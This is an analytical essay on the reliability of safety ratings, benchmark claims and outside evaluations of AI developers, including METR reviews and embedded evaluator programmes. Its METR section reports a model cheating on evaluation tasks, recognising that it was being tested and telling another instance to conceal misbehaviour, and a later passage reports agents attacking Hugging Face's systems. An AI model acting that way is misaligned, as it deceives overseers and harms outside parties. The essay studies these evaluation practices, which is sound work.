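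SaferAI also scores whether a company describes a process, without judging whether the process is good. A company can score well for defining a danger threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or for committing to an audit by people who lack the necessary expertise. Conversely, xAI scored zero on protecting its models from theft because it says only that its security is appropriate, though it may have excellent security that it prefers not to describe. Stelling and colleagues reply that companies ought to document these practices publicly, and that a low score means the framework, as written, probably describes inadequate risk management.

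The Future of Life Institute looks at more evidence, but most of it also comes from the companies. The institute says it can't verify their individual claims and must assume that their official reports are true. If a company said in the survey that its outside testers could publish whatever they liked, a reviewer would have to accept this unless a journalist or a former employee had revealed otherwise. The institute also says it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. It doesn't grade spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

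The institute's reviewers have some evidence that doesn't depend on what the companies say, such as benchmark results, lawsuits and investigative reporting. But the institute regards good benchmark results as a minimum, because a model that scores well may still cause serious harm in real use. It also warns that it may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as whether staff take safety seriously.

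Both sets of scores go out of date when companies revise their policies. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic is based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. A newer version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It introduced a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The Future of Life Institute says that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores in the 2025 paper are no longer SaferAI's latest for any company.

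### AI Lab Watch

Ratings can also stop altogether. Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch assessed how well leading companies were working to prevent catastrophic risks from AI. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI scored them almost equally, partly because AI Lab Watch covered companies' safety research and other conduct as well as their frameworks. As of July 2026, the site had last been updated on 15 September 2025. His related site on companies' safety claims, AISafetyClaims.org, dated from two weeks earlier.

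The Future of Life Institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research as evidence for the existential safety grades. Its staff have to add newer research, along with work by companies the list never covered.

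## How far can the raters themselves be trusted?

The Future of Life Institute also uses material from raters other than AI Lab Watch. It says it uses SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks, and that SaferAI's staff gave it the evidence they had collected. Arena supplied the old leaderboards that helped the institute decide which companies to include. Agreement among these bodies about a company is therefore not fully independent confirmation. Some of them also have an interest in the result, because they sell services to developers, have helped write a developer's policy, or campaign for stricter rules.

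### Two safety ratings of five companies

SaferAI and the institute both grade Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The table gives each company's rank among the five, followed by its score.

| Company | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (34%) | 1st (2.67) | 1st (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 2nd (33%) | 2nd (2.31) | 2nd (2.28) |
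| Meta | 3rd (21%) | 5th (1.10) | 4th (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 4th (20%) | 3rd (2.08) | 3rd (2.01) |
| xAI | 5th (16%) | 4th (1.17) | 5th (0.65) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of companies and *d* is the difference between a company's places in the two rankings. SaferAI's ranking and the July 2026 ranking differ only in that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Each moves by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9.

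Five companies are too few for this correlation to prove much. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those rankings would give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so two raters who ranked them at random would agree this closely about 4% of the time. The correlation is also sensitive to small differences in score. SaferAI put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, and the reverse order would have raised the correlation to 1.

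The ratings were also made at different times. By the time the Future of Life Institute's July reviewers saw the evidence, Anthropic had replaced the policy that SaferAI's researchers graded, and Meta had published a more detailed framework. The institute's December 2025 edition is a fairer comparison because it is closer in date. In that comparison, Meta's two rankings differ by two places and Google DeepMind's and xAI's by one each, so the squared differences add up to 6 and the rank correlation falls to 0.7. A random ranking would agree at least that well about 12% of the time.

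The institute's two editions don't agree perfectly either. Eight companies appear in both, and their two rankings have a correlation of 0.79. Some companies' conduct changed in the seven months between editions, and so did the panel. But in December the companies ranked fourth to eighth were within 0.19 points of one another, so small changes in score were enough to reorder them. Google DeepMind, in third place, was 0.91 points ahead of the fourth company. The same three companies led both editions by a wide margin. That lead is much more reliable than the order of the companies below them.

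### Scope, measurement and weights

The two raters rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite order partly because they assess different things. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework is more explicit about how its models might cause harm and how the company will monitor them after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The institute's reviewers also consider what companies do outside their frameworks, where Google DeepMind does much better than Meta. In July it received a C+ for risk assessment and a B- for information sharing, while Meta received a D+ for both.

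The raters also differ when they judge the same subject. The institute's July reviewers had SaferAI's indicators and evidence when they graded safety frameworks alone, but they still put Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-). In December they had given Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same grade, a C+, while SaferAI put Google DeepMind 13 points behind OpenAI. Letter grades hide some differences, but SaferAI evidently saw a much larger gap between those two companies than the reviewers did.

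Changing the weights can also reverse the order of two companies. SaferAI counts its four dimensions equally, which puts Meta ahead of Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind scores higher only on risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and the other three for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) examined the same three sources of disagreement in ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, which investors use to choose shares. The sources are scope (which subjects a rater covers), measurement (how it judges a subject) and weights (how much each subject counts). Measurement caused the most disagreement, followed by scope, while weights mattered little. If the same is true of ratings of AI developers, agreeing on common weights would do little to reduce disagreement. Raters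 would have to agree on what counts as good evidence about, say, a company's whistleblowing policy.

Berg and his colleagues also found that raters who gave a company a good mark on one subject tended to give it good marks on others. Their general impression of the company may have influenced the individual marks. The Future of Life Institute reduces this risk by having reviewers grade only the domains they know well. SaferAI is more exposed to it because a single researcher assigned most of its first scores.

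The borrowed material does not explain why SaferAI and the institute agree as much as they do. Without the safety-framework domain, the five companies would still have finished in the same order in July, because the gaps between their overall scores are too large for one domain to close. But both raters read many of the same company documents. If a company misreports its practices convincingly, both may give it too much credit, and their agreement would make the mistake harder to notice.

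### Why DeepSeek does better on transparency

Eight companies appear in both the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the July 2026 AI Safety Index. The two middle columns of the table below show their points by topic, taken from Wan and colleagues' results. One column covers computing power and basic facts about the model, such as its size and design, and the other covers risks, safeguards and monitoring after release.

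| Company | Transparency score and place | Computing power and model facts (out of 13) | Risks, safeguards and monitoring (out of 22) | Place in the AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 (1st) | 1 | 16 | 1st |
| Google | 41 (2nd) | 1 | 11 | 3rd |
| OpenAI | 35 (3rd) | 0 | 17 | 2nd |
| DeepSeek | 32 (4th) | 7 | 2 | 7th |
| Meta | 31 (5th) | 5 | 7 | 4th |
| Alibaba | 26 (6th) | 4 | 2 | 5th |
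| Mistral | 18 (7th) | 0 | 8 | 8th |
| xAI | 14 (8th) | 1 | 2 | 6th |

The rank correlation is 0.79, and would be 0.93 without DeepSeek. DeepSeek's two ranks differ by three places, which accounts for half of the sum of squared rank differences used to calculate the correlation.

DeepSeek earns many of its points in the transparency index by disclosing how it built its model, including what hardware it used, how long the final training run took, and how it divides computing power among its teams. The AI Safety Index has no indicators on these subjects. On risks, safeguards and monitoring, which both indices cover, DeepSeek ties for last in the transparency index too. The two results are compatible because DeepSeek is fairly open about engineering but discloses very little about safety.

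This doesn't explain every difference. If the transparency index used only those 22 safety-related indicators, its correlation with the AI Safety Index would fall slightly, to 0.71, because Mistral would rise to fourth. Mistral discloses some safeguards for the businesses that use its models, but it has no safety framework, and the institute's reviewers gave it an F in five of the six domains.

Which company is the outlier also depends on the date of the ratings compared. The transparency index came out in the same month as the December 2025 AI Safety Index, and the two have a correlation of 0.71 across the seven companies they share. xAI has the largest gap, ranking fourth of the seven for safety and last for transparency. It had answered the institute's survey for that edition of the safety index, so the reviewers had information that it had not otherwise published.

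Figures can conflict even within one publication. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28 in one passage, but 46 and 31 in the rest of their results. The lower scores may come from an earlier draft. The eight companies rank in the same order with either pair, but someone who copied from the wrong passage would report incorrect scores.

### Who pays the raters, and what else they want

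Arena and Artificial Analysis have investors to satisfy, and both sell services to the AI developers they rank. A rater may hesitate to adopt a rule that would drive away a large customer, even if developers can't buy a higher place. Both companies publish their methods, and Arena's rules prevent a developer from hiding the score of a public model once testing has begun. These safeguards let outsiders catch some kinds of favouritism, but they are less useful against decisions that could favour a customer without breaking any rule, such as which tests to include in an index.

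Epoch AI has taken money from two of the companies it ranks. Google DeepMind provided funding for the Capabilities Index, and OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a test that Epoch runs. A developer that pays for a test may see questions its rivals can't. Epoch withholds some FrontierMath problems from OpenAI to check whether OpenAI's models do equally well on problems the company hasn't seen. This protects the scores better than a promise not to train on the questions would, but it can't show whether Epoch would have designed a different test for a different funder.

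SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies it rates, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in their footnotes. G42 came third of twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. A company that drafts its policy with SaferAI will learn what SaferAI's researchers look for, so its policy would probably do well even with a neutral scorer. But readers can't tell from the score whether this or favouritism explains G42's result.

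Readers can check each mark, because SaferAI publishes the passages and arguments behind it. A stricter reader would have to lower G42's marks by about eight steps of 25 percentage points, on criteria of average weight, to bring it level with Meta. Leaving G42 out would not change the median score of 18%. Still, SaferAI could easily have asked someone outside the organisation to score G42.

SaferAI also seeks grants and works on AI standards and policy. On Manifund, a site where grantmakers fund projects, one funder was willing in principle to give it at least another $300,000, but worried that combining ratings, standards and policy advice would strain an inexperienced leadership team. Grants make SaferAI less dependent on developers, but they may also tempt it to score companies low, since low scores strengthen the case for the standards it wants them to meet.

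The transparency index had a conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of its joint lead authors, started a job at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. Google finished second among the eight companies in the table above. Wan and colleagues state that they had finalised all the scores before he started, that he took no further part in the project, and that Rishi Bommasani, another lead author, independently reviewed his contributions. The review is more reassuring than the start date, because people usually discuss a job before they begin it. Two people also scored every indicator independently, so one scorer would have had difficulty raising Google's total alone.

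Bommasani also has an outside role. He was one of 13 experts who wrote the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with EU law. Companies that signed it scored an average of 11.2 points higher on the transparency index than those that didn't. Wan and colleagues say the code came too late to have affected how much companies disclosed, even though crediting it could have made Bommasani's work look successful. The index also has an advisory board of outsiders, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. According to Stanford CRFM, the board advises on the index's design and presentation.

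The Future of Life Institute has a political interest, since it campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its index gives companies credit for endorsing the superintelligence statement that the institute organised and for answering the institute's own survey. With equal weights, these two indicators could add about 0.13 points to a company's overall score. In July only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were clearly close enough for that to change their order, so the effect on the ranking is small. But such indicators make it easier for a company with a poor grade to dismiss the index as advocacy.

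The Future of Life Institute's staff leave the grading to outside experts, so they could have more influence through their choice of indicators and evidence. They selected these reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". The second criterion seems to mean only that reviewers have no stake in the companies, since several have taken public positions on AI. David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements.

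Raters with no prior view on how dangerous AI is would be hard to find, since most people who know enough to grade a company's safety plans have probably formed one. A panel that is unusually worried may grade every company harshly, which would affect the letter grades more than the ranking. The ranking could be distorted when a company openly disagrees with the panel. For example, the institute criticises Mistral's leadership for downplaying the most serious risks. A reviewer who thinks those risks are real will see this as a failing, but one who shares Mistral's view may see it as good judgement.

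### Evidence that payment affects findings

Evidence from other industries suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the checker. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly divided plants into two groups. One group kept the usual system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors could earn more by being accurate.

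Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true pollution was higher. Auditors under the new system reported much more truthfully, and the plants they visited reduced their pollution. Because the researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, the new system very likely caused both changes. But it combined several reforms, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from how auditors were paid and how much from the repeat measurements.

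Credit ratings provide evidence on what happens when raters compete for clients. Bond issuers generally pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and for a long time Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less useful for predicting which companies would default. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. But it is what one would expect if issuers can take their business to a more generous agency.

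Neither case matches the AI raters exactly. The Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and the transparency team don't depend on fees from the companies they grade, so the Gujarat results are not direct evidence of bias in their scores. The comparison with credit ratings fits Arena and Artificial Analysis better, since developers can be their customers and can choose which ranking to put on a launch page. But a developer can't stop a rater from testing a public model, whereas a bond issuer can decline to hire an agency.

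Raters that take no fees may still need the companies' cooperation. Far fewer companies agreed to write their own reports for the transparency index in 2025, when several of its indicators became stricter, though that change may not have caused the drop. But raters have some reason to be lenient if they want companies to return, and some reason to be harsh if they want attention from the press or policymakers.

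The outside evaluators whom developers hire to test a model before release are the closest parallel to the Gujarat auditors. The developer chooses them, usually decides what access they get, and can hire someone else next time. To judge an evaluator's independence, a reader first needs to know who it is. The institute's survey asks about evaluators' ties to each developer, but four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey. In the transparency index, only five of the 13 companies named the parties they had contracted to evaluate risk. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that did not.

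## Do independent checks confirm what developers report?

An independent tester and a developer can get different figures without either making a mistake. They may have used different settings, tested different versions of the model, or measured slightly different things. Readers can't interpret the gap until someone finds its cause, which is usually possible for capability scores but much harder for safety claims.

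### One model, two scores

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published both that score and one of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores are for the same games, and they differ because of what each harness let the model remember.

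ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
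| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, maximum for 62.7% and high for 99.9%. The gap between harnesses is 35.9 points when both use maximum effort and 45.1 points when both use high effort. The higher-scoring harness, the Provider Adapter, also cost less, at $18,817 for the high-effort run compared with $40,705 for the Standard harness.

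OpenAI had argued for such a harness in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a harness that suited its models, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

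Both scores are valid, but they have different uses. A customer who will use Astra through OpenAI's own software should care more about the higher score, while someone comparing developers needs the same conditions for all of them. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels, but news reports sometimes omit the labels. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

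### Other gaps, and a close match

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the public version after its release in April 2025 and got about 10%. The gap probably had several causes. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems, and the released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had shown in December. OpenAI's figure may well have been accurate, but customers could not buy the system that achieved it.

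Some gaps are due to plain error, like the HealthBench scores that OpenAI had to correct in the Astra system card.

Results are most likely to agree closely when both testers run the same code on a model that anyone can download. For example, when Hugging Face ran the original MMLU code on LLaMA 65B, its result was within half a point of Meta's published score. The matching 99.9% scores for Astra are weaker confirmation because OpenAI was probably quoting ARC Prize's result rather than a separate run of its own.

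### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

One tester can also get very different figures from the same results. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

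METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then finding the length at which the curve predicts 50% success. Cheating on the longest tasks can greatly affect this estimate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three legitimately, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% (3 out of 7) if the tester discards the cheating attempts. The model is above 50% at that length only if cheating counts as success.

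| Treatment of cheating | Sol's estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the middle estimate is very imprecise. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures is a reasonable default, but it may underrate a model that cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

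METR still concluded from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI, the company under review, supplied those scores.

### Why safety claims are harder to re-run

ARC Prize could explain Astra's two scores because it controlled the test and could run the model under both sets of conditions. People checking a safety claim often can't do either.

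Outside testers may not have access to the model. Developers use new models internally for weeks or months before release, and they run many safety tests on versions without the usual safeguards. METR could test a "railfree" version of Sol only because OpenAI provided one. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up its harness. An outsider with an ordinary account would have had none of this and could easily have underestimated what the model could do.

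A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains information that would be useful to that person, so publishing the questions may be dangerous. This gives developers a sound reason to keep such tests private, but secrecy also makes a badly designed test harder to detect. Missing test settings, which make collected benchmark results hard to compare, are a greater problem for private tests because outsiders can't rerun the tests to work out the settings.

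The model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR observed that Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported cases in which the model told another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this open misconduct. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Testing the finished model could not show whether it behaved better or had learned to hide its misbehaviour.

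Finally, a safety claim is often an argument with many steps and no single score to reproduce. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, for example, argued that the risks from AI-automated research were low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR thought had too small a sample, badly framed questions, and answers that were too coarse. Earlier METR research had also shown that people are poorly calibrated in such surveys.

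METR had much more access for its second attempt, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report's August edition. METR agreed with the most important conclusion, that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Evidence that readers can't see

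METR published a broader study of Anthropic on the same day. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks on it and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive. Both figures could be right, since individual productivity and company-wide progress are different things, but the size of the difference is a good reason not to infer company-wide progress from a survey about individual productivity.

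The 1.9 figure uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and includes models Anthropic hasn't released, so nobody else can recalculate it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

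Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, though it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. Readers can't check the evidence themselves and have to trust METR's judgement of it, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

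The terms vary even between METR's own reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic provided only its internal report and kept the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post on Sol. METR said it had not changed its conclusions as a result, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

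### Reporting standards

Better reporting would solve some of these problems without giving outsiders any new access. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers the chemical and biological tests in system cards. It asks a developer to explain:

- which threat the test relates to, and what score would be a cause for concern;
- how the developer built and marked the test, with an example question;
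- which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards, and how it tried to get the model's best performance;
- how much the scores varied, and how people or other models did on the same test;
- how the results led to its conclusion about risk.

A developer can provide nearly all of this without publishing the dangerous questions. Readers could then see, for example, that a model scored below human experts but that the developer had tested it with its safeguards on. They still couldn't confirm that the score was correct.

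Staufer, Yang and colleagues also proposed audit cards in 2025, which apply the same idea to the outside evaluator. Each card records who the evaluators are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed their work. METR's notes on redactions and approval rights already cover part of this. Without such details, a reader might give a review of a single document the same weight as an 11-week investigation.

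### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that disclosure alone can't be enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, based on how much auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust.

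| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What an audit can establish | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information; auditors rely heavily on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, the peak of practice in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on company statements | Risks across the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
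| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Stronger conclusions about systems, procedures and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | No |

The proposed access includes the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could work on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

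Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. An auditor would list the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion when one of them no longer held. Otherwise a company could keep citing an audit after changing the model or removing a safeguard.

Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence from more auditing. This matters more for the claim that private auditors should do so much of the work than for the distinction between the levels, which is useful whoever does the audits. The proposal does also include a body to supervise private auditors.

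### From testing before release to working inside the company

OpenAI says outsiders have tested its models before release since GPT-4. For o3, it gave them early versions as well as the final candidates. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers. More recently, Apollo compared GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier, pre-release versions of the model for signs of deception and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

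Some evaluators had begun to look beyond individual models before the summer of 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR published an investigation on 26 August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

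Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. It proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access.

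Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model design.

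METR is the only evaluator with that much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. So "independent evaluator" can describe very different arrangements at the same company.

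**OpenAI** announced four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and probably its monitoring systems |
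| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Embedded evaluators study important subjects and can look for evidence that no outside test would provide. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six plans to spend four months on questions such as whether training rewards models for subverting oversight. But each project covers only part of the company, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a visit of only six weeks.

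Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

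The rules on publication are also stricter for what employees say. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can't publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

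Employees may also be reluctant to talk. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

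Developers have security reasons for limiting evaluators' access, since an evaluator with employee-like access at several developers would be an attractive target for attackers. METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Commercial ties between evaluators and developers raise a problem separate from who pays. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing embedded evaluators having other significant business with the developers they assess. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers,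 so its project looks more like technical help than an audit.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, since it covers the company's risks, incidents and safety practices and relies less on what the company chooses to hand over. OpenAI's four projects are narrower and seem closer to AAL-1, although they give evaluators more access than most earlier tests did. Neither arrangement would let an evaluator rule out deliberate deception. Both are voluntary, and the developer can decline to renew them.

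## What makes a poor score costly, and have developers changed?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave their evaluators access voluntarily, and most other outside monitoring also depends on what developers choose to disclose. Economists have argued that sellers should disclose even if no law requires it, because buyers will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. This argument, known as unravelling, appears in Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). It works well for some products, but several of its assumptions fail for AI safety.

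### Why silence should look bad

Suppose three sellers offer products with safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Each seller knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the three scores but not which seller has which, and they pay more for a product they expect to be safer.

If nobody discloses, buyers expect a score of 60 from every seller, so the seller with a 90 gains by proving its score. Buyers then expect an average of 45 from the other two, so the seller with a 60 gains by proving its score too. Buyers can then work out that the remaining seller has a 30. With more sellers, the same reasoning continues until all but the worst have disclosed.

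The chain can break if disclosure is expensive. If proving a score costs as much as a seller would gain from 20 extra points, the best seller still benefits from disclosing, because it gains 30 points. The middle seller would gain only 15, so it stays silent.

Disclosure can hurt AI developers. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that publishing a model's risks could expose a company to claims from people it harms. Because developers have such reasons to withhold information, a buyer can't tell whether one that does so is hiding bad news or protecting a trade secret. In the 2025 transparency index, Anthropic described the information for 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary. Amazon acknowledged that it didn't disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30, yet all three companies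 finished in the top half.

Buyers must also notice when a seller leaves out test results. A bank choosing a model for its staff may ask for them, but someone who opens a free chatbot probably doesn't know which tests to ask about. If half the buyers don't notice and still expect 60 from the worst seller, while the other half assume 30, that seller gets an average of 45 by saying nothing and only 30 by disclosing.

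The argument works only if sellers know their own scores and buyers can check them. If a seller can claim a score of 90 without proof, the worst seller will claim it too. Outsiders can re-run a public coding test but not most safety tests, and a developer may not know how dangerous its own model is if the model recognises when it is being tested.

Most importantly, buyers must care about the harm. Someone who eats at a dirty restaurant may get ill, but if a model helps an attacker make a weapon, most of the victims will be people who never bought anything from the developer. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which only $1 million would fall on customers. If customers consider only their own losses, they will pay at most $1 million extra for the safeguard, so the developer would lose money on it even if every customer understood its benefits.

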